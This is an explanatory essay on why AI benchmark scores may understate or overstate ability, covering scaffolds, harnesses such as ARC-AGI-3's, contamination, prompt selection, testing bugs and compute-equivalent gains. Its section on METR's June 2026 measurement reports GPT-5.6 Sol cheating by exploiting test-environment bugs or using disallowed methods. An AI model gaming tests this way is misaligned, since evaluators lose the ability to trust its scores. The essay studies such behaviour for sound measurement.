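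The memo task shows how much results can depend on the way a model works inside a scaffold. With mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.6 Sol collected the facts in a table and wrote a short program to check them against each other. It solved every problem, at an average cost of $0.58. With OpenCode, it often reread the memos or used further model calls to check them, and it solved 10% of the problems at an average cost of $3.11. Both scaffolds let the model write and run programs, so a missing tool doesn't explain the low score with OpenCode.

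The rise from 60% to 68% with the best scaffold is weak evidence that scaffolds help this model. Every task score is an even percentage, which suggests 50 problems per task. If so, the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 4 points. The 68% also benefits from selection, because mini-swe-agent was the best of four scaffolds on the same problems. Choosing the best protocol for each task would give an average of 76.5%, but selection inflates that figure even more.

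Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored 0% on all four tasks without a scaffold. With OpenCode, it averaged 38.5% and scored 92% on tracing. GPT-5.6 Sol leads it by 60 points without scaffolds, by 2 points when both use OpenCode, and by 29.5 points when each uses its best scaffold.

Pham and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to gain more from scaffolds. The best scaffold added 33 points for GLM-5.3, which started at 0%, and 15 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which started at about 10%. But Kimi-K2.6 also started at 0% and gained only 1.5 points.

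### When the scaffold does the work

Scaffolds can also bring in a stronger model's work. In August 2026, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones. The tasks came from four benchmarks on theory of mind, with questions about what the characters in a story know, believe or want. The builder, as the paper calls the strong model, received 195 questions with answers and could revise its scaffold as often as it liked. The team then tested the weaker model in the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions. (These seem to include the 195, but that can have raised the scores only slightly.)

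GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a scaffold. Across 57 scaffolds from eleven builder configurations, it averaged 76.3%, and the best run reached 91.2%. The full GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold, so a good scaffold added more than moving to the larger model. A scaffold that people designed for such questions scored 93.9%, slightly above the best of the 57.

These scores are much weaker evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini can do than they seem, because answers produced without calling the model don't show its ability. In the best run, ordinary program code answered 86% of the questions on its own. In another run, code written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered nearly all of them and scored 87.9%. The questions in BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, are so regular that fixed rules can answer all of them correctly.

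Some of the remaining gain probably came from correcting the form of the answers. On MMToM-QA, where every question has two options, the model scored 41% without a scaffold, clearly worse than guessing. This could be because it gave unusable answers or confused "most likely" with "least likely". All 57 scaffolds enforced an answer format, and 45 had special rules for negated or reversed questions.

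Qian and colleagues nevertheless describe scaffolding mainly as a way to recover ability that the model already has. They cite a correlation of 0.75 between the gain on a benchmark and the room for improvement. But a low starting score increases both, so the two would tend to be correlated even if the scaffolded score were unrelated to the model's own ability.

The best evidence of hidden ability comes from the six runs in which GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffold. It averaged 68.1%, a gain of 19 points, with no help from a stronger model. It did have labelled examples and several rounds of revision, so this score is a lower bound on what it can do with those resources.

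Gemini-3.5-flash rose from 76.1% to an average of 87.1%. Nearly all of that gain came from BigToM, and every builder's scaffolds lowered the model's average score on at least one other benchmark.

### A null result from METR

These experiments might suggest that professional scaffolds, which companies refine over many months, would beat simple research scaffolds by a wide margin. In February 2026, METR tested this with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It measured time horizons, here at a 50% success rate. It compared Claude Code with its own ReAct scaffold, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with its own Triframe scaffold, using GPT-5. Triframe has the model propose several possible actions at each step, rate them, and carry out the best one. (Starace's planner-actor-rater is loosely based on it.)

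Neither commercial scaffold was significantly better. METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the results at random many times and recalculating both horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, which is a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which corresponds to a lead for Triframe of about one standard error and could easily be luck.

Those percentages don't show how large a difference the test could have missed, because a small noisy test of two equally good scaffolds would also give about 50%. METR ran the comparison on its new task suite, which includes 69 task families from its HCAST collection, but with only two models and one commercial scaffold for each. It concludes that the choice of scaffold makes no huge difference, which doesn't rule out a moderate one.

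METR considered other explanations. Its scoring program had rejected a few correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks, so METR re-marked them. Claude Code's score still seemed to be rising at the limit of 8 million tokens, but a preliminary run with 32 million barely changed the time horizon. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might have helped the commercial scaffolds moderately. It didn't test GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI specialised for Codex, but doubts that using it would have more than doubled the horizon.

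The commercial refinement plausibly didn't show up in the results because companies build these products for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run without anyone watching. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Claude Code's to-do lists sometimes led Opus 4.5 to finish a poor plan when it should have started again.

METR had also used the better of its own scaffolds for each model. In its preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. The null result shows that two competent scaffolds can perform about equally well, but a poor one can still hurt performance, as AutoGPT's results in METR's 2024 tests of GPT-4 showed.

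### SWE-bench and the history of a leaderboard

Controlled comparisons hold something fixed, but a public leaderboard usually lists whatever combination of model and scaffold each team submits. In SWE-bench, a system must repair a real software project, and the repair is marked by running tests, some of which are faulty. In the first systems, in 2023, a search program chose files that looked relevant and put them in the prompt, and the model had to write the whole repair in one reply, without running anything. From 2024, scaffolds such as SWE-agent let the model work as an agent, so it could explore the project, edit files, run the code and try again.

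A rise in the leaderboard's top score over those years therefore reflects both better models and a very different way of using them. The leaderboard doesn't show how much each contributed, because few teams reran the old models in the new scaffolds.

Some evidence suggests that the scaffold contributed a lot. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting paper by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues that gives two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of problems that people had checked. The score was 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. However, Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the 29-point gap isolates the scaffold's effect only if both scores come from the same version.

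When the scaffold changes, the order of models on a leaderboard may change less than their scores. Starace also cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga, which covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable. The GAIA results are compatible with this. Haiku and Gemini scored highest with different scaffolds, but Gemini was far ahead of Haiku with all three scaffolds.

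### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, and scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the benchmark's Semi-Private set of games on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran both tests.

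The harnesses differ in what they keep from one request to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the visible notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

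Astra's two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize tested all six settings with both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Provider Adapter outscores the Standard harness by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by 81 at low effort. Effort greatly affects scores with the Standard harness but hardly changes them with the Provider Adapter, which beats the best Standard run by 34 points even with no reasoning.

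Despite their higher scores, the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every effort level, for instance $17,332 against $26,098 at maximum. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. It also gave the model no hints and no outside program to reason for it. The memory it preserved is a resource too, but one that costs unusually little. Most of the difference therefore reflects Astra's existing ability to solve these games when its earlier reasoning is not deleted.

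ARC Prize defends the Standard score as the one that compares models fairly, because every model gets the same minimal interface and must decide for itself what to write down. It believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. When OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

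OpenAI defends the other score because it trains its models to keep their private reasoning and runs them that way in its own products. A harness that discards the reasoning tests the model in a condition its users rarely meet. Using the same interface for every model can also put some at a disadvantage, since a model that works in private loses more when its reasoning is discarded than one that writes everything in its notes. ARC Prize's comparison with people also supports keeping the reasoning, because human testers remember what they were thinking a minute earlier.

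Which score to use depends on the question. As a lower bound on what Astra can do, 99.9% is the tighter of the two. For comparing different companies' models, the Provider Adapter has a drawback, because each company's own memory features would affect the result and nobody outside the company can read the reasoning those features preserve. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that each result uses one or the other, so readers have to check the label before comparing two entries.

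The adapter also gives the model much less help than some other scaffolds do. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code, and for one maze game it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The Strands Agents team claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its open-source scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. ARC Prize has not verified the claim. If it is correct, most of Astra's lead over Opus 5 with the Standard harness disappears when both models have a good scaffold, though scores this close to 100% can't show which model is better.

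### The missing cell for GPT-5.6 Sol

After Astra's launch, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, a technology news site, points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores come from different harnesses, and admits that it had made the same comparison. These scores are diagonal cells in the two-by-two test, so they differ in both model and harness.

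| ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private set | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | missing |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The total rise is 92.1 points. If the model changes first, it accounts for 54.9 points (60%), and the harness for the other 37.2 (40%).

Calculating the contributions in the opposite order, changing the harness first and then the model, requires Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the Semi-Private games. If that score is $x$, the harness accounts for $x-7.8$ points and the model for $99.9-x$. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's July experiment on the 25 public games, where retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. That figure can't simply be substituted for $x$, because OpenAI ran the test itself and the public games seem easier for Sol.

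It can still give a rough idea. If the adapter multiplied Sol's Semi-Private score by the same factor of 2.9, $x$ would be about 22%, and the harness would account for 16% of the total rise. If it added the same 25 points, $x$ would be about 33%, and the harness would account for 27%. Together with the first order, this puts the harness's share between 16% and 40%.

The model probably accounts for most of the rise whichever change is counted first, though the exact share depends on the missing score. For the harness to account for more than half, Sol would have to score above 54% with the adapter, well above the 38.3% it scored on the public games. Comparing 99.9% with 7.8% overstates the progress between models, but the rise under one harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

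## When a fixed-protocol score overstates ability

A benchmark score is no longer a lower bound on ability when a fault in the test makes it too high. The model may have seen the questions in training, the tester may have reported only the highest score from many prompts, the model may have cheated, or a bug in the test program may have given it the answers. Other faults make scores too low, as probably happened on ARC-AGI-3 when the Standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning.

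### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination, unlike training on the test task, puts the test questions themselves or their answers into a model's training data. Suppose a share $c$ of the questions has leaked, and the model gets a share $m$ of the leaked questions right and a share $s$ of the others. Its expected score is

$$(1-c)\,s+c\,m=s+c\,(m-s).$$

If a fifth of the questions have leaked and two models have memorised all the leaked answers, the model that can solve 60% of new questions scores 68%, and the one that can solve 20% scores 36%. The weaker model gains twice as much. Contamination can therefore flatten a scaling curve, or steepen it if the larger models have memorised more.

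*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) measured the effect with GSM1k, a new set of problems made to test for overfitting to GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation contributed. The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop, so the drops in other models were probably not just due to harder problems. Several model families did worse on the new set at almost every size, so contamination can raise scores across a whole family. Still, 8 points is small compared with the 62-point difference that the protocol made to PaLM's GSM8K score.

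### Errors in both directions on SWE-bench Verified

For recent models, the clearest evidence of contamination comes from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from public code that many model developers use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the task. GPT-5 could see the answers, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems the models could recall, and recalling a repair on request doesn't prove that a model uses it when solving the problem.

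The audit also found tests that reject correct repairs. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49 of these, the tests require a particular implementation, such as a function name missing from the task description. In another 26, the tests check for things the description doesn't specify. For example, the tests for one problem cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

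The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Tests that reject correct repairs lower a model's score, so by themselves they don't stop the score from being a lower bound. But when combined with contamination, they can favor a model that remembers a detail missing from the problem description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its chain of thought on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the tests required but the description didn't clearly specify.

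Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had risen in six months. The points may still reflect GPT-5.2's ability, since a model that remembers a parameter's name may also be able to repair the bug, and fair tests would have accepted the repair without the name. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination adds, so its claim that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement is stronger than its evidence. But the audit does show that it isn't safe to treat a SWE-bench Verified score as a lower bound. SWE-Bench Pro, which AISI used in its study of token budgets, looks safer, because OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination there and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word.

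### The luckiest of twenty prompts

A tester can also inflate a score without any leak, by trying many prompts on the test questions and reporting the best result. Suppose twenty prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the tester scores each on 100 questions with independent errors. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the twenty is on average 1.87 standard errors above 50%. The tester therefore reports about 59%, but the winning prompt would average 50% on new questions.

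For $k$ equally good prompts with true accuracy $s$, each tested on $n$ questions, the expected best score is approximately

$$s+e_k\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}\,\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $e_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\rho$ is the correlation between the prompts' errors. The table gives the result for a true accuracy of 50% and no correlation.

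| Prompts tried | Best score on 100 questions | Best score on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

Ten times as many questions removes about two-thirds of the bias. Correlated errors also reduce it. A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias for twenty prompts on 100 questions, to 4.7 points.

Scores also overstate ability when a program searches automatically for better prompts or scaffolds and is scored on the questions it used to choose them. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, cite a study by Hu and Tang of programs that repeatedly change a system and keep whatever scores higher. When the programs used 16 questions to select changes, the final scores exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was much smaller. In Xu and Chen's own first study, four selected prompts scored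 66% to 70% on the 150 questions used to choose them and about 62% to 63% on the test set.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that even choosing prompts on a separate development set, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3, overstates what a model can do with a few examples, because the choice uses many more labelled examples than the prompt contains. They tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they chose among about twelve prompts using only the five solved examples in the prompt. One method was cross-validation, which measures how well the model predicts each example's answer from the other four.

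Prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Some of the gap may be luck, because Perez and colleagues seem to have used the same 120 questions both to pick the best prompt and to report its accuracy.

GPT-3's published few-shot scores are still valid lower bounds, but only on what GPT-3 can do for someone with enough labelled data to choose a good prompt. Someone with only five examples should expect worse performance. This difference can also distort a scaling curve, because a smaller model with a prompt chosen on extra data has often beaten a larger one whose prompt was chosen using five examples.

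### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. The result depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated, by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
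|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

For a single task, let $n$ be the number of runs, $h$ the number of legitimate successes and $x$ the number of cheating runs. The success rates under the three rules are then

$$\frac{h}{n}\;\le\;\frac{h}{n-x}\;\le\;\frac{h+x}{n}.$$

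If a model attempts a task six times, with one legitimate success and three cheating runs, its success rate is 17% when cheating runs count as failures, 33% when they are excluded, and 67% when they count as successes. If all six runs involve cheating, excluding them leaves no data. This happened on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

The horizons differ even more than these success rates because METR estimates them from a curve fitted to results at all task lengths. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. A model that succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks therefore has a mostly extrapolated horizon.

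Only the first rule can give a lower bound, because it gives no credit for these runs even where the model might have solved the task legitimately. The bound holds only if reviewers catch every case of cheating. Discarding the runs assumes that they would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, as does excluding Opus's crashed runs in the GAIA study. That assumption inflates the score if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting the runs as successes measures how often the model can pass by any means, which may interest a security team but doesn't measure software skill.

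METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judges that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Cheating may also depend on the wording of the prompts and tasks, so changing the protocol could change even the 11.3-hour figure. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

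### A repair that wasn't one

Bugs in the testing program can be harder to notice than cheating, because they affect every run. Xu and Chen ran into this problem while searching for a better scaffold for Qwen3-1.7B-Longevity, a small model tuned on the biology of ageing. The search began with a limit of 64 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. One scaffold appeared to improve results by querying the model again with reasoning switched off when the first reply had used nearly all its tokens. The gain appeared again on a second batch of questions.

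A later audit found that in every past call that could be checked, the testing program had sent the model the correct answer, formatted as one of the model's own earlier replies. The second batch couldn't reveal the leak because the same program had run it. Xu and Chen found the leak by comparing the server's count of prompt tokens with the number in the prompt they had meant to send. The difference matched the length of the leaked answer.

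After fixing the leak, they ran a new test on 556 questions. The starting setting produced no readable answer to any of them, so almost any change would have looked like progress. Switching reasoning off alone, which the search had never tried, did about as well as the two-step repair and used 47% as many tokens.

They then ran four studies with hypotheses and analysis rules set in advance. In the first two, they introduced known faults and measured the effects. Leaking the answers raised Intern-S1-mini's accuracy by 14 points on one sample and 16 on another, and Qwen3-14B's by 43 and 40. Counting every unreadable answer as "A" raised three models' accuracy by 21 to 29 points. Across all the faults, a second sample clearly reproduced the distortion in 9 of 20 cases, though the study design largely determined the result in seven of these. The answer leak was not among the nine, because the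 samples were too small to show that its effect was the same in both.

Xu and Chen also split each gain into parts, to find out whether a new setting gave better answers or just more readable ones. The total change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=\Delta_V+\Delta_B+\Delta_L,$$

where $\Delta_V$ comes from questions that only the new setting answered readably, $\Delta_B$ from questions that both settings answered readably, and $\Delta_L$ from questions that only the old one did. On GSM8K, SmolLM3-3B scored 10.8 points higher with reasoning off than with a 512-token limit on reasoning and answer. The three parts were +19.7, –3.6 and –5.3 points. Where both settings gave a readable answer, switching reasoning off made the model slightly less accurate.

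In 7 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations in the first two studies, most of the gain from switching reasoning off came from answers that became readable. The higher scores can still be valid lower bounds, but it is a mistake to read the rise as better reasoning when the old score was low because the model ran out of tokens before answering.

A score can also rise because the model learns which answer is most common. On questions about ageing and survival, Qwen3-14B scored 20.3% with reasoning off. Two automatically improved prompts raised this to 54.0% and 54.5%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.9%. With these prompts, the model answered "Yes" in 95% and 98% of its readable replies to the survival questions.

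Some gains remained under this comparison. In the third study, two small models classified the sentiment of financial news. The prompts found by the search beat the best fixed answer by 14 to 20 points and beat turning reasoning off by 12 to 17. These results counted as confirmatory under the rules set in advance. All the models in these studies had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the automatic search could change only the text of the prompt, so the results don't show how often such faults affect tests of frontier models.

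### Restoring the lower bound

The best protection against contamination is to test models on new questions that developers can't have trained on. Questions stop offering this protection once they are public, which is why OpenAI recommends writing tasks privately and password-protecting published datasets. Testers also need to choose prompts and scaffolds using one set of questions and report results on another.

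METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a process that combines several of these precautions. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small development set, then runs each task in a separate test set six times. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before METR finalises the scores. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Reading transcripts can also expose contamination, as it did when GPT-5.2 recalled the release notes. It may not reveal that a testing program sent the answers, so it is also useful to check token counts and make comparisons with a fixed answer.

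Even after these checks, the lower end of the sampling interval is a safer bound than the observed score. Suppose the prompt that scored highest, at 59%, scores 51% on 400 new questions, which gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 47%. Without new questions, the tester can correct for having tried twenty prompts by requiring 99.75% confidence for each one. That lowers the limit for the original 59% to about 45%, and the correction remains valid when the prompts' errors are correlated.

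Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes a score look more precise than it is. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have a 50% success rate, treating six runs per task as independent would make the score's confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

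## The size of the gap in units of training compute

Even a score gain that passes these checks is hard to compare with gains on other benchmarks. Seven points on a school mathematics test may represent much more or much less progress than seven points on a test of general knowledge. Some researchers therefore convert gains into training compute. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to raise the score as much as the technique does.

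### Reading the gain off a scaling curve

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) express the gain from a technique as a ratio of training compute. They take a model trained with compute $C$ and find its score with and without the technique. They then estimate the compute $C'$ at which a model without the technique would reach the higher score. The gain is $C'/C$. On a plot of score against training compute, $C'$ is where the curve for models without the technique reaches the improved score.

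If plain scores rise by $b$ points for every tenfold increase in compute, a technique that adds $\Delta$ points has a compute-equivalent gain of

$$10^{\Delta/b}.$$

If a benchmark score rises 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a technique that adds 7 points is equivalent to multiplying training compute by $10^{7/15}$, or about 2.9. The same 7 points can correspond to a very different factor if the score rises faster or slower with compute.

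| Rise in plain scores per tenfold compute | Compute-equivalent gain of 7 points |
|---|---|
| 40 points | 1.5 |
| 15 points | 2.9 |
| 5 points | 25 |
| 2 points | 3,200 |
| 0 points | undefined |

A huge factor may therefore mean only that extra training barely raises scores on that benchmark. Small errors in the slope also matter, because the slope is in the exponent. If the true slope were 10 points instead of 15, the factor would be 5.

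Real curves also flatten near the top. Suppose plain scores follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve that rises by 15 points per tenfold increase in compute at its steepest. Going from 50% to 57% then takes about 3 times the compute, while going from 90% to 97% takes about 135 times. If faulty questions cap the score at 95%, a plain model can't reach 97% with any amount of compute.

A technique that changes the slope has no single compute equivalent. If it raises the slope from 15 to 20 points, its compute-equivalent gain more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain also depends on which model's compute is adjusted. At a scale where the technique adds 7 points, a plain model needs 2.9 times the compute to match the higher score, but a model with the technique could match the plain score with 2.2 times less compute.

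In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the gain as a function of compute. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of neural network, and found that the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, so the 77-fold advantage they give for 2017 compute levels is an extrapolation.

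### The estimates of 2023

Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results for 14 techniques of five types: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5 would, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20.

Their best estimates come from cases where a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the models' training compute then gives a lower bound on the gain without fitting a curve. For chain of thought, they used GSM8K, where PaLM 62B with worked examples outscored PaLM 540B with direct answers. Both models had trained on 780 billion tokens, so compute was proportional to size and the lower bound is 540/62, or about 9 times.

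The estimate for tools comes from comparing Toolformer with GPT-3. Toolformer has 6.7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took just over 20 times as much compute to train (about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 1.5 × 10²²). The two models come from different families, so some of Toolformer's lead could have causes other than tool use.

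The third case is the trained verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K. A fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, trained to predict whether a solution was correct, picked one. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outscored a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues call this roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size. Davidson and colleagues put it at 26, apparently because they took the smaller model to have 6.7 billion parameters.

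This result depended on the full training set of 7,500 problems, since the verifier gave no benefit with small training sets. Answering also took about 200 times as much compute. The score rose with more samples up to about 400 per problem and then fell, probably because the search found wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and say they are not highly confident in the individual estimates. They usually kept the highest estimate available for each benchmark, and the inventors of a technique tend to publish the benchmarks on which it does well. PaLM 540B was also trained on too little text for its size. A large model trained on enough text would have scored higher, so the factor of 9 for chain of thought is probably too high.

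A second estimate for chain of thought, from newer models with 52 billion parameters, supports this suspicion. On seven benchmarks, mostly not mathematical, the gain was only 1.2 to 2. On an eighth, a set of algebra problems, chain of thought improved the score, but the method gave 0.05, which would imply a loss. This happened because the larger model scored worse than the smaller one without chain of thought, so the fitted line sloped downwards.

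The weakest estimates rely on extending a line that relates benchmark scores to the logarithm of training compute. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 and took perhaps ten times the compute to train. A scaffold called LATS scored 39 points higher than plain ReAct, so Davidson and colleagues calculated that the improvement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. They call this very uncertain, since the line is based on only two points and the result lies far beyond both.

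Such extrapolations can be far off. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of GSM8K. The next year PaLM, with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, solved 74.4% using worked examples and voting.

### Thinking longer instead of growing larger

A verifier replaces training compute with inference compute, so a fair comparison has to count both. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this on the MATH benchmark, comparing Google's PaLM 2-S* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters.

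Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and inference about 2. If the larger model has $M$ times as many parameters, the totals match when the smaller one uses

$$M+3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1)$$

times its normal inference compute, where the two $D$s are the numbers of tokens in pretraining and in all later use. With $M=14$, a model whose lifetime use comes to 16% of its pretraining tokens can spend about 258 times as much on each answer. If its use comes to 22 times the pretraining tokens, it can spend only about 16 times as much.

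On easy and medium questions, or with light use, the smaller model generally did better with the extra inference. On the hardest questions, the larger model usually did better, and extra inference helped the smaller one little. Snell and colleagues conclude that training and inference compute can't be exchanged one for one.

The conditions favoured the smaller model. Snell and colleagues had fine-tuned it either to revise its answers or to check individual steps, while the larger model answered once. They also sorted the questions by difficulty using 2,048 sampled answers per question, and left the compute this took out of the comparison.

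*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500 by using extra inference and a second model that rates each step. It would be a mistake to quote 405 as the compute-equivalent gain, because training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, and the paper finds that the best inference strategy varies with the model, the rating model and the difficulty of the problem.

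### Reasoning models

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the main recent estimate for reasoning models. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, o1's score matched the curve's prediction for a model trained with about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. Estimates for other benchmarks and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

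These figures are inferred from a fitted curve, and Epoch regards them as highly uncertain. One known bias makes them too low, because later GPT models also benefited from better training methods. This makes the curve steeper than compute alone would, so the same gain in points converts to a smaller multiple of training compute.

Epoch also tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking. It assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and compared the two with 3.7's extended thinking on and off. Training and thinking contributed about equally, so a total factor of 10 would split into a factor of about 3 from each. Only the factor from thinking comes from changing the protocol on fixed weights, and it took 10 to 20 times as many output tokens.

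Reasoning training can also use more compute than the techniques of 2023, most of which needed less than 1% of the original training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training used about 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model.

A more basic problem is that the training compute of current frontier models is not public. The LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* relies on data that its writer no longer considers relevant, partly because Epoch has no accurate compute figures for recent closed models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) says its estimates cannot account for differences in training data. A reader of another LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objected that its detailed results ranged from a factor of 1.15 to one of 2.65 ×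 10¹⁶, though both came from the same method.

### Do the gains multiply?

Davidson and colleagues suspected that techniques used together usually give less than the product of their separate gains. For example, a technique worth a factor of 5 and another worth a factor of 10 would usually give less than a factor of 50 together. They had too little data to check this. Their combined estimate of 3,900 for OpenAI's InstructGPT doesn't test it, because they calculated that figure by multiplying a factor of 30 for fine-tuning on demonstrations by a factor of 130 for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

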